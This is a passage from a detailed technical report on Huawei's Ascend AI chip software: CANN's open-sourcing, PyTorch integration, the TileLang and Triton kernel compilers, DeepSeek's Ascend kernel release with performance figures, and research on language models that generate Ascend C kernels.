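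Most of these differences are tiny, but a language model can amplify them. It scores every possible next token, and if the top two scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the answer can change too. Because the text may differ even when nothing is wrong, engineers check a migrated model by comparing its scores with the original's within a tolerance, or by comparing benchmark results.

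Number formats can produce larger differences. Ascend's *Adaptation to Atlas AI Processors* describes lists that developers can use to control the precision of individual operators, which helps when one sensitive step makes the result inaccurate. Huawei has also designed its own 8-bit format, HiFloat8, which varies how many bits go to a number's exponent and how many to its digits. It rounds differently from standard FP8, so a model tuned for one format needs its accuracy checked again in the other.

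### From MindSpore to PyTorch

Huawei first promoted its own framework, MindSpore, which it designed together with its chips and released as open source in 2020. A company that adopted MindSpore got software made for Ascend, but it had to rewrite its models and could not directly use the many open models and tools that researchers publish for PyTorch. This rewriting was in addition to the kernel work.

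Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework, in 2023. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, which examined a system built from 384 of the older 910C chips, found that adapters existed for PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, but that moving real code to Ascend took effort.

In September 2025 Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend business, set out a strategy of working with projects that developers already use. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the company's account of his speech, names PyTorch, Triton, the inference engine vLLM, and veRL, a library for the reinforcement learning often used in post-training. Huawei promised to contribute its new features directly to these projects. The account does not mention MindSpore, which Ascend's website still offers alongside PyTorch and TensorFlow.

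Supporting PyTorch through an adapter was probably the most useful decision Huawei made for customers leaving CUDA. Model developers overwhelmingly publish in PyTorch, so one good adapter saves thousands of separate rewrites. But Huawei now has to keep up with interfaces and release dates that others decide.

### Opening CANN

At the same event Huawei gave dates for opening the rest of CANN's source code, which it had begun to release the month before. It said it would release all the operators by the end of September, and the graph engine (GE), Ascend C, a set of specialised libraries and its MindIE inference engine in December. Huawei also promised 30,000 development boards and a large amount of free computing capacity each year.

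| Date | What Huawei announced |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Operators due that month; graph engine, Ascend C, libraries and MindIE due in December; a technical steering committee |
| February 2026 | Links with more than 50 outside projects |
| July 2026 | 67 CANN projects with 12.44 million lines of code; more than 3,500 active developers a month |
| September 2026 | More than 5,200 active developers a month; 61% of developers from outside Huawei; more than 90 outside projects |

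The February figure comes from GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), whose headline suggests that Huawei finished opening CANN's source code about six weeks after its deadline. The short article lists partners and projects but gives no release date for any component. MindIE sits above CANN, so a complete release of CANN would not necessarily include it. 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026) reported from an AI conference in Shanghai that by July Huawei was describing all of Ascend's basic software as open. Huawei clearly delivered most of what it had promised, in the sense that a very large body of code became public within a year, but it is harder to establish whether each part arrived on time.

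The code was also changing quickly. In September Zhu Zhaosheng, who runs strategy for Huawei's computing business, said the community was merging more than 30,000 new lines a day, according to 东方财富网's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026). At that rate, it would merge as many lines as the July total in about 14 months. This is a sign of activity, but it also gives anyone who builds on CANN many changes to follow.

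Open code lets customers read a kernel, find a fault and fix it without waiting for Huawei, but they cannot tell from the code who decides what goes into the next version. Huawei set up the steering committee to make those decisions, but its announcement did not list the committee's members or voting rules. The adapter has a separate technical committee and four working groups, one of which handles documentation and ease of use.

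Wang Tao, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the 61% figure in a speech on 17 September. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a text supplied by the company, describes this as the first time outside developers had outnumbered Huawei's own. If the share applies to the 5,200 active people, about 3,200 came from outside and 2,000 from Huawei. Huawei's staff could still write most of the code, because the figure measures the share of people, and someone who corrects one line may count as much as an engineer who spends a year on the attention kernels.

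### A place on PyTorch's website

In the same speech Wang said that developers could now install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website, and that Ascend was the first Chinese platform available this way. This is true, but the menu on PyTorch's *Get Started* page offers only CUDA, AMD's ROCm and plain CPUs. Ascend users have to follow a link to a second page, called Additional Platforms.

PyTorch's maintainers created this page in June 2026, after some argument in its pull request, can-gaa-hou's *Add additional platform page for third-party vendor* (2026). One reviewer, dvrogozh, wanted a clear distinction between platforms that the PyTorch community supports and those it does not, because an outside company could change its testing or release dates without asking anyone. The maintainer albanD disagreed and thought users should see no difference, since the location of the code is a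 technical matter.

Another participant wanted any listed platform to be reliable, to have a place for reporting bugs and to trail PyTorch by no more than a few days. The developer fffrog, who was coordinating the work, replied that meeting all three was very hard, especially the last.

The draft rules for the page, in PyTorch's *Additional Platforms Integration Guide*, require a public and stable build, documentation, a support channel, active maintenance and support for Linux. They set no minimum for speed or the number of working operators. A listing therefore makes Ascend easier to find and install and commits Huawei to maintaining the adapter, but it does not certify that a given model will run well.

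Huawei treats the listing as a step towards native support. In the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Fred Li, who leads open-source development for Huawei's computing business, calls Ascend the "first additional platform in PyTorch" and says the company is still working towards having PyTorch's developers build, release and distribute the Ascend version together with the others.

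According to PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* (2025), a chip maker that keeps its adapter in a separate package can work at its own pace, without waiting for PyTorch's reviewers. However, it has to catch up when PyTorch changes. Cambricon, another Chinese chip company, decided to submit its changes to PyTorch's main code first, even though a single patch can take months to get through review. 凤凰网's *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026) describes this policy and credits Cambricon with contributions to seven of PyTorch's main modules. In September 2026, Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud each gained a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board.

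### Four million developers or 5,200

Two counts of Ascend developers from 2026 measure different things. In February, Li Yongle, who manages open source for Huawei's computing business, put the number at 4 million, according to GMT8 Press. Seven months later, Huawei reported 5,200.

An average of 5,200 people are active in the CANN open-source community each month. This figure leaves out nearly everyone who only uses the software. An engineer who runs PyTorch models on Ascend every day but never visits the community's website is presumably not counted.

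Huawei did not explain how it counted the 4 million. Such totals usually include everyone who has ever registered for an account, a course or a download, and this one may not even refer to Ascend alone. Li was presenting figures for Ascend and for Kunpeng, Huawei's line of general-purpose processors, and in September Wang gave a total of more than 4.16 million developers for Kunpeng. The February number was therefore probably either Kunpeng's or a total for both. It may also be the source of the figure of more than four million that Tom's Hardware gave for Huawei's platform. If so, the error came from mixing up Huawei's own statistics, although it first appears to have come from the similar number for CUDA.

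So neither figure measures how many people can program an Ascend chip. The monthly count is more informative because it describes recent activity and Huawei has reported it more than once. It rose by almost half between July and September, but Huawei referred to "developers" in one case and "users" in the other, and may have changed its method. For a rough comparison, 凤凰网 puts PyTorch's contributors at 12,000, from more than 2,000 organisations, apparently counted over the project's whole history. CANN's community is respectable by that standard, but its members have had far less time to find and fix each other's problems.

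### Bugs and documentation

Besides the bugs and weak documentation, the complaints that Blablová and Rahman collected in 2025 included frequent runtime crashes and poor integration with other software. Forrester added that the community was small and that CUDA had far more third-party libraries.

Huawei has made the most progress on integration. Its own list of projects that support Ascend natively includes Transformers, the standard library for open language models, DeepSpeed for training, and llama.cpp for running models on modest hardware. Developers who use mainstream tools will now often find that Ascend support already exists.

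Ascend's documentation has improved. It includes English pages on moving models to Ascend chips, with a troubleshooting guide and lists of models that already work. But the installation guides still contain many exact version numbers and workarounds, and some are mainly in Chinese. Newcomers have to know which guide matches which release.

There is less evidence on bugs and crashes. Huawei has published no failure rates that would allow a comparison with 2025, and the developers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2026 still saw a significant disadvantage. The adapter's README includes a disclaimer that it is "for debugging and development purposes only". The disclaimer is probably legal caution, since Huawei promotes the software for large-scale training and inference, but a customer running a paid service on it would want a firmer commitment from Huawei in the contract.

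## Writing kernels in Triton and TileLang

Huawei's PyTorch adapter is enough for many models that use only standard operators. But the companies that develop the most advanced models write many of their own kernels, and CUDA kernels don't run on Ascend. Triton and TileLang are higher-level kernel languages whose compilers can produce code for both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

### Why frontier laboratories write their own kernels

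PyTorch normally runs one operator at a time, so each kernel reads its inputs from the chip's main memory and writes its result back there, even if the next kernel uses the same numbers. Suppose a model scales, shifts and rounds the data for 4,096 tokens, with 7,168 16-bit numbers per token. The array takes up 56 MiB, so three separate kernels move 336 MiB in and out of memory. A single kernel that combines the steps, called a fused kernel, moves 112 MiB. Steps this simple spend nearly all their time moving data, so the fused kernel can be almost three times as fast.

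Starting a kernel also takes time, which adds up in models with many small steps. TileRT, an inference engine from the group that maintains TileLang, compiles all the work for generating a token into one kernel that stays on the chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT reached 500 tokens per second per user on GLM5, a 744-billion-parameter model, using one server with Nvidia's B200 GPUs. This was about three times as fast as ordinary inference engines on Nvidia's larger GB300 system. At that speed, each token takes two milliseconds. The hypothetical model described earlier, with 1,200 kernel runs per token, would have only 1.7 microseconds for each run, which is about as long as it takes to start a kernel.

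Laboratories also invent operations that no chip maker has a kernel for yet. The DeepSeek library *TileKernels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has kernels for Engram and manifold hyper-connections, two of DeepSeek's additions to the usual language model design. A researcher could test either idea with standard PyTorch operators, but training a large model that way would waste a lot of expensive chip time.

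Fast kernels take a long time to write. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that senior engineers often spend weeks tuning a thousand or more lines of code for a single matrix multiplication. A chip maker's library spares developers this work for standard operators, but they cannot change how its kernels work internally or merge their own steps into them. For years the usual alternative was to write CUDA C++, so the labs with the most unusual models built up the most code that ran only on Nvidia chips.

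### Blocks instead of threads

A CUDA programmer describes the work of one thread, while a Triton or TileLang programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers. OpenAI released Triton in 2021, and a team at Peking University started TileLang. The TileLang kernel below multiplies the two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices from the earlier example, in the form that programmers use for Nvidia GPUs.

```python
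@T.prim_func
def matmul(A: T.Tensor((1024, 1024), "float16"),
           B: T.Tensor((1024, 1024), "float16"),
           C: T.Tensor((1024, 1024), "float16")):
    with T.Kernel(4, 8, threads=256) as (bx, by):
        a = T.alloc_shared((128, 64), "float16")
        b = T.alloc_shared((64, 256), "float16")
        sums = T.alloc_fragment((128, 256), "float32")
        T.clear(sums)
        for k in T.Pipelined(16, num_stages=2):
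            T.copy(A[by * 128, k * 64], a)
            T.copy(B[k * 64, bx * 256], b)
            T.gemm(a, b, sums)
        T.copy(sums, C[by * 128, bx * 256])
```

The `T.Kernel` line divides the product into 4 × 8 = 32 tiles of 128 by 256. For each tile, the kernel reserves space for a piece of each input and for the sums. It then loops 16 times, each time copying in two pieces that are 64 numbers deep and multiplying them. The 32 tiles take 512 of these multiplications in all, the same number as in the version worked out by hand. With `num_stages=2`, the compiler generates the code for double buffering, so the programmer doesn't have to write a second set of buffers or the signals between the copying and the arithmetic.

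雷峰网 reports that such a kernel takes just over 30 lines, compared with more than 500 in CUDA. The CUDA figure must refer to a highly tuned kernel, because a simple CUDA kernel takes about a dozen lines.

On Ascend, the compiler takes over most of the steps that made the hand-written version difficult.

| Step | Ascend C | Triton | TileLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the algorithm | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer |
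| Choose the tile size | Programmer | Programmer, or automatic trials | Programmer, or automatic trials |
| Place the tiles in on-chip memory | Programmer | Compiler | Programmer names the kind of memory; compiler assigns the space |
| Make the units wait for each other | Programmer | Compiler | Compiler |
| Fetch the next piece early | Programmer | Compiler, with optional settings | Programmer sets the number of stages; compiler writes the code |

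SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend by tile-ai* lists automatic synchronisation, buffer reuse and pipelining among the features of TileLang's Ascend version. It also lists automatic vectorisation, which turns a loop over single numbers into instructions that work on whole vectors.

Triton leaves more to the compiler than TileLang does. Triton programmers do not specify which on-chip memory a block should go in, and they often describe the block by giving the address of every number in it. This suits GPU threads, but an Ascend compiler must detect that the addresses form a regular rectangle before it can copy the whole block with one instruction. TileLang's `T.copy` specifies the rectangle directly, so the compiler does not have to infer it, though the kernel takes a little longer to write.

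### From Triton code to an Ascend binary

Triton's compiler was designed around GPUs, so Huawei needed another way to compile Triton programs for its Ascend chips. Its version, Triton-Ascend, translates them into Huawei's AscendNPU IR. An intermediate representation (IR) is the form a program takes inside a compiler, between source code and binary. AscendNPU IR is the basis of Huawei's BiSheng compiler and was built with MLIR, a widely used compiler toolkit.

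Hai Lijuan, Huawei's architect for AscendNPU IR, presented its design on 1 August 2026. According to Singh, in *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*, AscendNPU IR has two layers. The first, HFusion, is hardware-independent and merges operations. If a kernel multiplies two matrices, scales the result and applies an exponential, HFusion can combine the scaling and the exponential.

The second layer, HIVM, handles everything specific to Ascend. It assigns the multiplication to the cube and the scaling and exponential to the vector cores. It places each block in one of the on-chip buffers and rearranges the matrices into the small square blocks that the cube requires. On the 950, it can pass the product from the cube to the vector cores over the new on-chip connection. Each cube on the 950 works with two vector cores, so the compiler splits the vector work in half. For attention,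 it schedules the steps so that the cube can start on the next block while the vector cores finish the previous one.

HIVM then hands the program to LLVM, a standard set of compiler tools, which produces the binary.

This arrangement also helps existing Ascend programmers, who have to change any Ascend C code that relies on data paths missing from the 950. A Triton kernel does not refer to L1 or the other buffers, so the compiler can generate different copy instructions for each generation from the same source. Singh reports that Huawei also extended HIVM to cover the 950's threads and register-based vector instructions.

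Triton can also help people who have never written a kernel. PyTorch's optional compiler fuses operators by generating Triton code, so a working Triton compiler for a new chip can make ordinary PyTorch programs run faster on it. Huawei has open-sourced Triton-Ascend and AscendNPU IR, and offers internships and paid tasks to attract outside contributors.

### Two routes from TileLang

TileLang is built on TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning that began at the University of Washington. TileLang's developers announced its first Ascend support on 29 September 2025, a year before DeepSeek's release. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration* describes two ways to compile TileLang for Ascend chips. One uses AscendNPU IR, so TileLang and Triton share the lower layers of the compiler. The other uses Ascend C and PTO, Huawei's set of instructions for working on tiles.

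DeepSeek's version of TileLang wraps Ascend C, according to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026). The programmer writes TileLang code in Python, and the compiler turns each operation into low-level Ascend C instructions. For Nvidia chips, the same stage of the compiler inserts tensor-core instructions instead. Another stage optimises the program for the chip. The last stage splits it into host and accelerator parts, much like the tiling program and kernel that an Ascend programmer would otherwise write separately.

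雷峰网 explains that TileLang's developers separated the rules for each chip from the code that compiles, loads and starts a program. To support a new chip, they add a set of rules and leave the rest alone. TileLang's support is most complete for Nvidia. It also officially supports AMD's GPUs, Apple's Metal and the Ascend 950, and separate projects cover chips from several other Chinese makers.

Programmers still have some work beyond writing the kernel itself. The guide for xLLM, an inference engine that uses TileLang on Ascend, distinguishes between adding a new kernel and adding a "specialization", another combination of parameters for an existing kernel. xLLM's developers compile each combination in advance. A new kernel also needs a wrapper, which connects it to the rest of the engine and picks the right compiled version at runtime.

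### DeepSeek's release of 30 September 2026

DeepSeek first used TileLang partly for experiments. It released TileLang kernels with V3.2-Exp, an earlier model, and recommended them for quick changes and debugging in research, as AMD noted in its guide to the language. By V4, most of the operators DeepSeek used in training were written in TileLang.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five libraries. It explained why in an announcement, which 龙 quotes at length in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. DeepSeek argued that the first step towards a GPU software ecosystem under China's own control was a general, simple language that could reach the limits of the hardware. It had tested TileLang on Nvidia chips first, and hoped the Ascend version would serve as a model for makers of other AI chips.

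| Component | What it is for | Where the Ascend code is |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Writing and compiling kernels | Main TileLang repository |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication | Separate repository, DeepGEMM-Ascend |
| DeepEP | Sending data between chips, above all to and from experts | Separate repository, DeepEP-Ascend |
| TileKernels | Vector arithmetic and moving data | Same repository as the Nvidia code |
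| FlashMLA | Sparse attention, in which a token draws on only some of the earlier ones | Same repository as the Nvidia code |
| DeepSelect | Picking out selected items from large sets of data | Same repository as the Nvidia code |

The last column is based on the links that Shan and Patel give. DeepSeek described all six components as one-to-one counterparts of its Nvidia releases, but judging by the repositories, not all of them share the same code as the Nvidia versions. DeepSeek kept the two Ascend libraries for matrix multiplication and communication separate from their Nvidia counterparts, presumably because so much of the code is specific to one maker's chips.

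TileKernels comes closest to letting the same program run on any hardware. According to its README, it now has a second backend and selects between the two automatically at runtime, so developers call the same Python functions on Nvidia and Ascend. A model that uses these functions for expert routing or for converting numbers to FP8 needs no separate Ascend version of that code. The library covers inference and training, including the backward pass for Engram.

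TileKernels runs on the Ascend 950, so a company with thousands of 910B or 910C chips cannot use the library on them. It also needs CANN 9.2.0, which is newer than the 9.1.0 that Huawei pairs with version 2.12 of its PyTorch adapter. On Nvidia hardware, it needs a Hopper GPU, such as the H100, or a newer Blackwell GPU.

Two projects are named DeepEP-Ascend. One is a separate Ascend port of DeepSeek's communication library, with one mode for training and long prompts and another for quick responses, with a delay of less than 150 microseconds. Parts of DeepSeek's toolset therefore existed on Ascend in other forms. DeepSeek contributed a matching set for the newest chip, along with an assurance that every TileLang operator it uses in training has a fast Ascend implementation.

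### How fast the kernels are

The most detailed measurements are for FlashMLA. It has one kernel for prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once, and another for decoding, when it generates the answer token by token. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) gives DeepSeek's results on the Ascend 950 at release and after an update in November. 赵's *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (2026) adds the figures for Nvidia's B200. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and percentages in brackets are shares of the Ascend chip's limit.

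| Kernel | Ascend 950, September | Ascend 950, November | Nvidia B200 | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 410 (95%) | 425 (98.5%) | 1,350 | 31% |
| Decoding | 360 (83%) | 372 (86.1%) | 1,024 | 36% |

DeepSeek's statement that its kernels come close to the hardware's limits is true here, especially for prefill, so better kernels can add at most a few per cent to prefill speed on the Ascend 950. But the chip's limits are much lower than those of Nvidia's chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

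The percentages imply a ceiling of about 432 trillion operations per second, whereas Huawei quotes 486 trillion for the larger version of the 950PR. DeepSeek may have tested a different version. Shan and Patel found that the 950 has many variants, with different core counts and amounts of memory, because Huawei sorts both its chips and its memory by quality.

Decoding is further from the limit, but the kernel language has little to do with that. To save memory, the model stores its record of earlier tokens in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The kernel has to convert these to 16 bits before the cube can multiply them, and the conversion may not keep up with the cube. 东方财富网 also mentions memory speed and the time the cores spend waiting for each other.

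The November update included a new kernel that combines attention with the small steps before and after it, such as normalising the numbers, marking each token's position and converting the result to another format. Laboratories write large kernels like this because standard PyTorch would run these steps one after another.

For communication, 赵 reports that DeepEP reached 90% to 95% of the hardware's maximum bandwidth with 8 to 32 Ascend chips. According to an older README for *DeepEP*, DeepSeek measured 153 gigabytes per second within a server of eight Nvidia H800s, about 96% of the maximum of roughly 160. The two versions therefore use their hardware about equally well, though the percentages don't measure how fast the links themselves are. The Ascend test also used at most 32 chips, while the machine that DeepSeek and Huawei designed together has 128.

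In the *DeepGEMM* README, DeepSeek had reported up to 1,550 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication on the H800. The announcement gave no comparable number for Ascend, only the general statement that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests. On 1 December DeepSeek also published inference code that uses the libraries together.

### Liao Heng's argument

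Thirteen days before DeepSeek's release, journalists at a Huawei question-and-answer session asked what model developers thought of training on the 950DT. Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, replied that Ascend's first obstacle had been software rather than hardware. Two years earlier, he said, CUDA had a dominant advantage because the whole academic world had grown up with it and researchers were used to the convenience of using it with PyTorch.

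He argued that over the past 18 months models had become mathematically more complicated and very "fine-grained", meaning that they consist of many small pieces, so a program written only in PyTorch could no longer run efficiently. Even researchers who design algorithms therefore had to write large kernels, for which they needed new languages. Since they were learning a new language anyway, it no longer had to be CUDA. In his view the new compilers were replacing CUDA, which frontier laboratories now considered far less important than two years before. He thought Ascend was approaching parity in software.

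According to this argument, difficult new models leave Huawei less far behind if they make existing software obsolete, because every chip maker then has to start again. Otherwise, such models should favour the chip with the most software.

DeepSeek's behaviour supports part of this. It wrote most of V4's training operators in a language that Nvidia does not control, then paid to port them to Ascend. Shan and Patel describe V4's release as part of an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to make the chips useful.

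However, Liao Heng's claim that CUDA no longer matters to frontier laboratories is too strong. On Nvidia chips, TileKernels still requires the CUDA Toolkit. DeepGEMM's Nvidia version also needs CUTLASS, Nvidia's collection of C++ building blocks for matrix kernels. In December 2025, TileLang's developers added support for compiling to CuTe DSL, a newer Nvidia kernel language. Programmers who use TileLang don't have to write CUDA code themselves, but their kernels still depend on CUDA on Nvidia chips, just as they depend on CANN on Ascend.

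### Portable code and portable speed

A kernel that compiles for two chips may still be fast on only one of them. The TileLang kernel above loads its inputs in slices 64 numbers deep, and two copies of each slice take up 96 KiB of on-chip memory. The hand-worked Ascend version uses slices 256 deep, and two copies of those take up 384 KiB. That fits in Ascend's L1, but each processor on an H100 has only 228 KiB of shared memory. A kernel with the larger slices therefore will not run on the H100, while one with the smaller slices may lose speed on Ascend. Programmers need to set a different slice depth for each chip in the same source code, or write two versions of it.

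Some TileLang code is not portable even in principle. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang接入* shows a kernel that adds two arrays of 4,096 numbers. The kernel copies the arrays to the Unified Buffer, adds them with the `npuir_add` instruction and copies the result back. This is much shorter than the Ascend C version would be, but `npuir_add` exists only for Ascend. TileLang gives programmers enough control to get close to the hardware's limits, but code that uses this control is tied to one chip.

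DeepSeek promised a fast Ascend implementation of every TileLang operator it uses in training, but did not promise that the same source code would work for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. *TileKernels Metax* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a separate copy of the kernel library for chips from MetaX, another Chinese chip maker. Nobody would need to maintain a second copy if one source performed well on every chip.

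Even Nvidia's own GPU generations differ this much. A README for DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* from before the Ascend release lists a kernel for ordinary decoding that ran only on Hopper GPUs and one for ordinary prefill that ran only on Blackwell. DeepSeek's engineers wrote each of these kernels for a single generation, even though they had GPUs from both, full CUDA support and years of experience.

The largest gains sometimes come from changing the mathematics, as with the power-of-two scaling in the attention kernel by Liao and colleagues (not Liao Heng). A compiler that only arranges tiles and buffers would not have produced this change, because it does not alter the algorithm. Specialists are still necessary, but with TileLang they can spend more of their time on ideas like this and less on signals between buffers.

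Tuning a whole model takes longer still. SemiAnalysis estimates that engineers spent thousands of hours speeding up V4 inference across different chips. Most of their improvements went into vLLM and SGLang, so other companies can use them without repeating the work.

### Who benefits from a new kernel language

Liao Heng told the same journalists that China would have six or seven frontier laboratories over the next two years. His argument fits these laboratories best, because they employ kernel specialists, change their models quickly, and use so many chips that a small gain in speed saves many times an engineer's salary.

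A bank that runs an open model to answer customers' questions, by contrast, needs a version of vLLM that works on its chips and perhaps someone who can fix the installation. TileLang matters to the bank only indirectly, when DeepSeek or Huawei uses it to write a kernel that reaches the software the bank installs. This may happen sooner now that writing a fast Ascend kernel for a new model takes fewer lines of code, but the bank still depends on someone else to write the kernel and share it.

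Many CUDA users do not work on language models. CUDA's thousand or more libraries also serve fields such as engineering and scientific simulation, where a sparse attention kernel is of no use. DeepSeek has no reason to replace the libraries for these fields, so Huawei would have to find other partners or write the replacements itself.

The new languages also make it easier for customers to leave Huawei. A laboratory that writes its kernels in TileLang can move them to Ascend with less effort than CUDA code would need, but it can later move them to AMD or MetaX, or back to Nvidia, in the same way. It would have to retune the kernels, but it could keep most of the source code, and its engineers would not have to learn another language.

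## Using AI to write Ascend kernels

Even in TileLang, someone who understands the chip has to write and tune each fast kernel, and few people can. Language models could do some of this work, but the public code they were trained on includes a lot of CUDA and very little Ascend C. Their first attempts at Ascend kernels mostly failed.

### The pass-rate gap

The usual evidence for this is *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, July 2025), which tested seven language models on the same 285 tasks for Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips. Each prompt contained an operator written in PyTorch and one sample kernel, which added two arrays. Each model had one attempt per task, and its kernel passed if it compiled and gave acceptably accurate results on five random inputs.

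| Model | Version from | CUDA | Ascend C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 47.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | April 2025 | 44.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 21.4% | 2.5% |

Later papers often quote these results as at most 2.1% for Ascend C and 44.2% to 52.6% for CUDA. These figures cover only the three models that did best on CUDA. DeepSeek-V3 scored much lower on CUDA but reached 2.5% on Ascend C, a difference of only one correct kernel (seven instead of six) out of 285 tasks.

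Most of the Ascend kernels did not compile. In about three quarters of these failures, the compiler reported that the code used a name that did not exist. One model, for example, called a nonexistent function, `AscendC::Softmax`, to perform the whole operation. When Wen and colleagues replaced the example addition kernel in the prompt with a matrix multiplication kernel, GPT-4o went from none of the 17 matrix multiplication tasks to six.

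All of these models are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do unaided. Because of these results, researchers have supplied the missing knowledge in several ways.

### Training a model on Ascend C

The most direct remedy is to train a model on more Ascend code. In *AscendKernelGen*, Cao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) turned documentation and real kernels into examples with step-by-step reasoning. They trained a model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own kernels and training favours those that work on the chip. The finished model is based on Qwen3-32B, an open model, according to its hosting page, *KernelGen LM 32B RL*.

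On the benchmark's complex "Level-2" kernels, the share of tasks where at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from zero to 95.5%, and functional correctness reached 64.3%. But Gao, Pan and colleagues point out in *CANN Bench* (2026) that for many of the tasks, all the tests use arrays of a single shape. A kernel that works only for that shape would pass, even though a chatbot's kernels have to handle prompts of any length.

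*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to write Triton kernels for Ascend. On KernelBench, a widely used test set, it passed 73 of 100 tasks at the easiest level, 35 of 100 at the middle level and 10 of 50 at the hardest. Its kernels were faster than the reference on 23% of the easiest tasks, 7% of the middle ones and none of the hardest. So far, this kind of training has improved correctness much more than speed. A model's training also covers only the version of CANN it learned from, which is a problem because CANN changes quickly.

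### Writing in a simpler language first

AscendCraft, which Wen and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a general model with no special training. The model first writes the kernel in a small language that resembles Triton. The program specifies how to divide the work among the cores, the tile sizes, and which steps copy data in, compute, and copy data out. It omits details such as the padding for rows that break the chip's alignment rules. Human experts wrote sample programs for each category of operator, and the prompt includes the relevant ones.

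The model then translates its program into Ascend C in up to four passes, which cover the host program, the setup of buffers and queues, the calculation and, where necessary, alignment and padding. After each pass, a compiler checks the code and the model fixes any errors before continuing. This approach avoids the need to build a compiler for the translation, but the result is far less certain to be correct.

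In tests on 52 operators from MultiKernelBench, 98.1% of the kernels compiled and 90.4% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4, writing Ascend C directly, scored 13% on the same tasks. On the 910B, 46.2% of the kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch's normal mode, but speed varied by category. All five kernels for reductions, such as adding up the rows of an array, were correct, but none reached 80% of PyTorch's speed. The researchers left out matrix multiplication and convolution, which do most of the arithmetic in large models, because code for the cube does not follow the same three-stage pattern.

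AscendCraft did better on two kernels for DeepSeek's manifold hyper-connections. Its first versions ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as the equivalent PyTorch code. An experienced Ascend developer then spent a day improving them with an AI model's help, and raised these figures to as much as 15.9 and 7.2. Laboratories would probably use such a tool in a similar way.

### Supplying expert knowledge to a search

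An evolutionary search keeps several candidate kernels, has a language model vary them, measures the results on a chip and builds on the best. This works well for CUDA, but on Ascend every candidate may fail to compile, which leaves the search nothing to build on. *AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out what an Ascend expert knows in six levels: the programming model, typical patterns for each kind of operator, hardware limits, tiling formulas, function signatures and complete working kernels. The model receives all six when it writes a first version. Later it receives only what the current task needs, such as the tiling formulas when it is tuning for speed.

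For LayerNorm, an operator that rescales the numbers for each token, no attempts succeeded without this material. Providing the programming model alone raised the success rate to 40%, adding hardware limits raised it to 60%, and adding working examples raised it to 80%. The full system reached 90%. Qiu and colleagues describe the hardware limits as the largest single gain, although in their own results the hardware limits added 20 percentage points and the programming model added 40.

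In a wider test on 14 simple elementwise operators, which treat each number separately, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, solved 8 (57%) by search without any Ascend material and 12 (86%) with the full system. In a separate test of six operators, success rates were 90% to 100% for elementwise and normalisation operators and 56% for an operator that fused an addition with a normalisation. The system never managed to add a bias vector to every row of an array, which takes a few lines in CUDA.

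Giving the AI more freedom did not always help. On one activation function, an agent that could freely read files, edit code and run the compiler used 4.18 million tokens and improved its first kernel by only 0.04%. A simple loop of writing and repairing used 350,000 tokens and improved its kernel by 26%. The agent's first kernel was still the faster of the two, so Qiu and colleagues recommend using agents for the first draft and the simple loop afterwards.

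*AscendOptimizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Ascend C operators that already work. The system takes good kernels, removes one optimisation at a time, such as double buffering, and measures the result. If a kernel slows down, the system records the change for use on other kernels. It then uses these records to rewrite the target kernel and searches for better tiling.

One lesson, about handling the last partial block inside the main loop, came from work on an operator that limits numbers to a range. Applying it sped up an unrelated operator that enlarges images. Without the lesson, a model found the same improvement once in 100 attempts, even when it had the exact location of the bottleneck. Giving the model Huawei's official best-practice guide did not improve that rate.

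Across 101 operators from Huawei's open-source collection, the average speedup was 1.21 times, and just over half of the operators ran faster than before. The 13 most complex operators had the largest average speedup, at 1.89 times. Each operator took 230 trials of about two minutes, or nearly eight hours on the chip. That is a small expense compared with an engineer's time if the operator runs on thousands of chips, but it is harder to justify for one that a company rarely uses.

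### From a request to an installed operator

In October 2026 Huawei combined several of these ideas in CAKE, an open-source system that directs existing language models. Pan and colleagues designed it to deliver an operator that a PyTorch program can call, since a kernel that merely compiles still needs packaging and installation. It works in stages:

1. An engineer describes the operator in ordinary language or supplies an Ascend C version. CAKE turns this into a "contract", a file that lists the formula, the permitted shapes and number formats, and the test cases.
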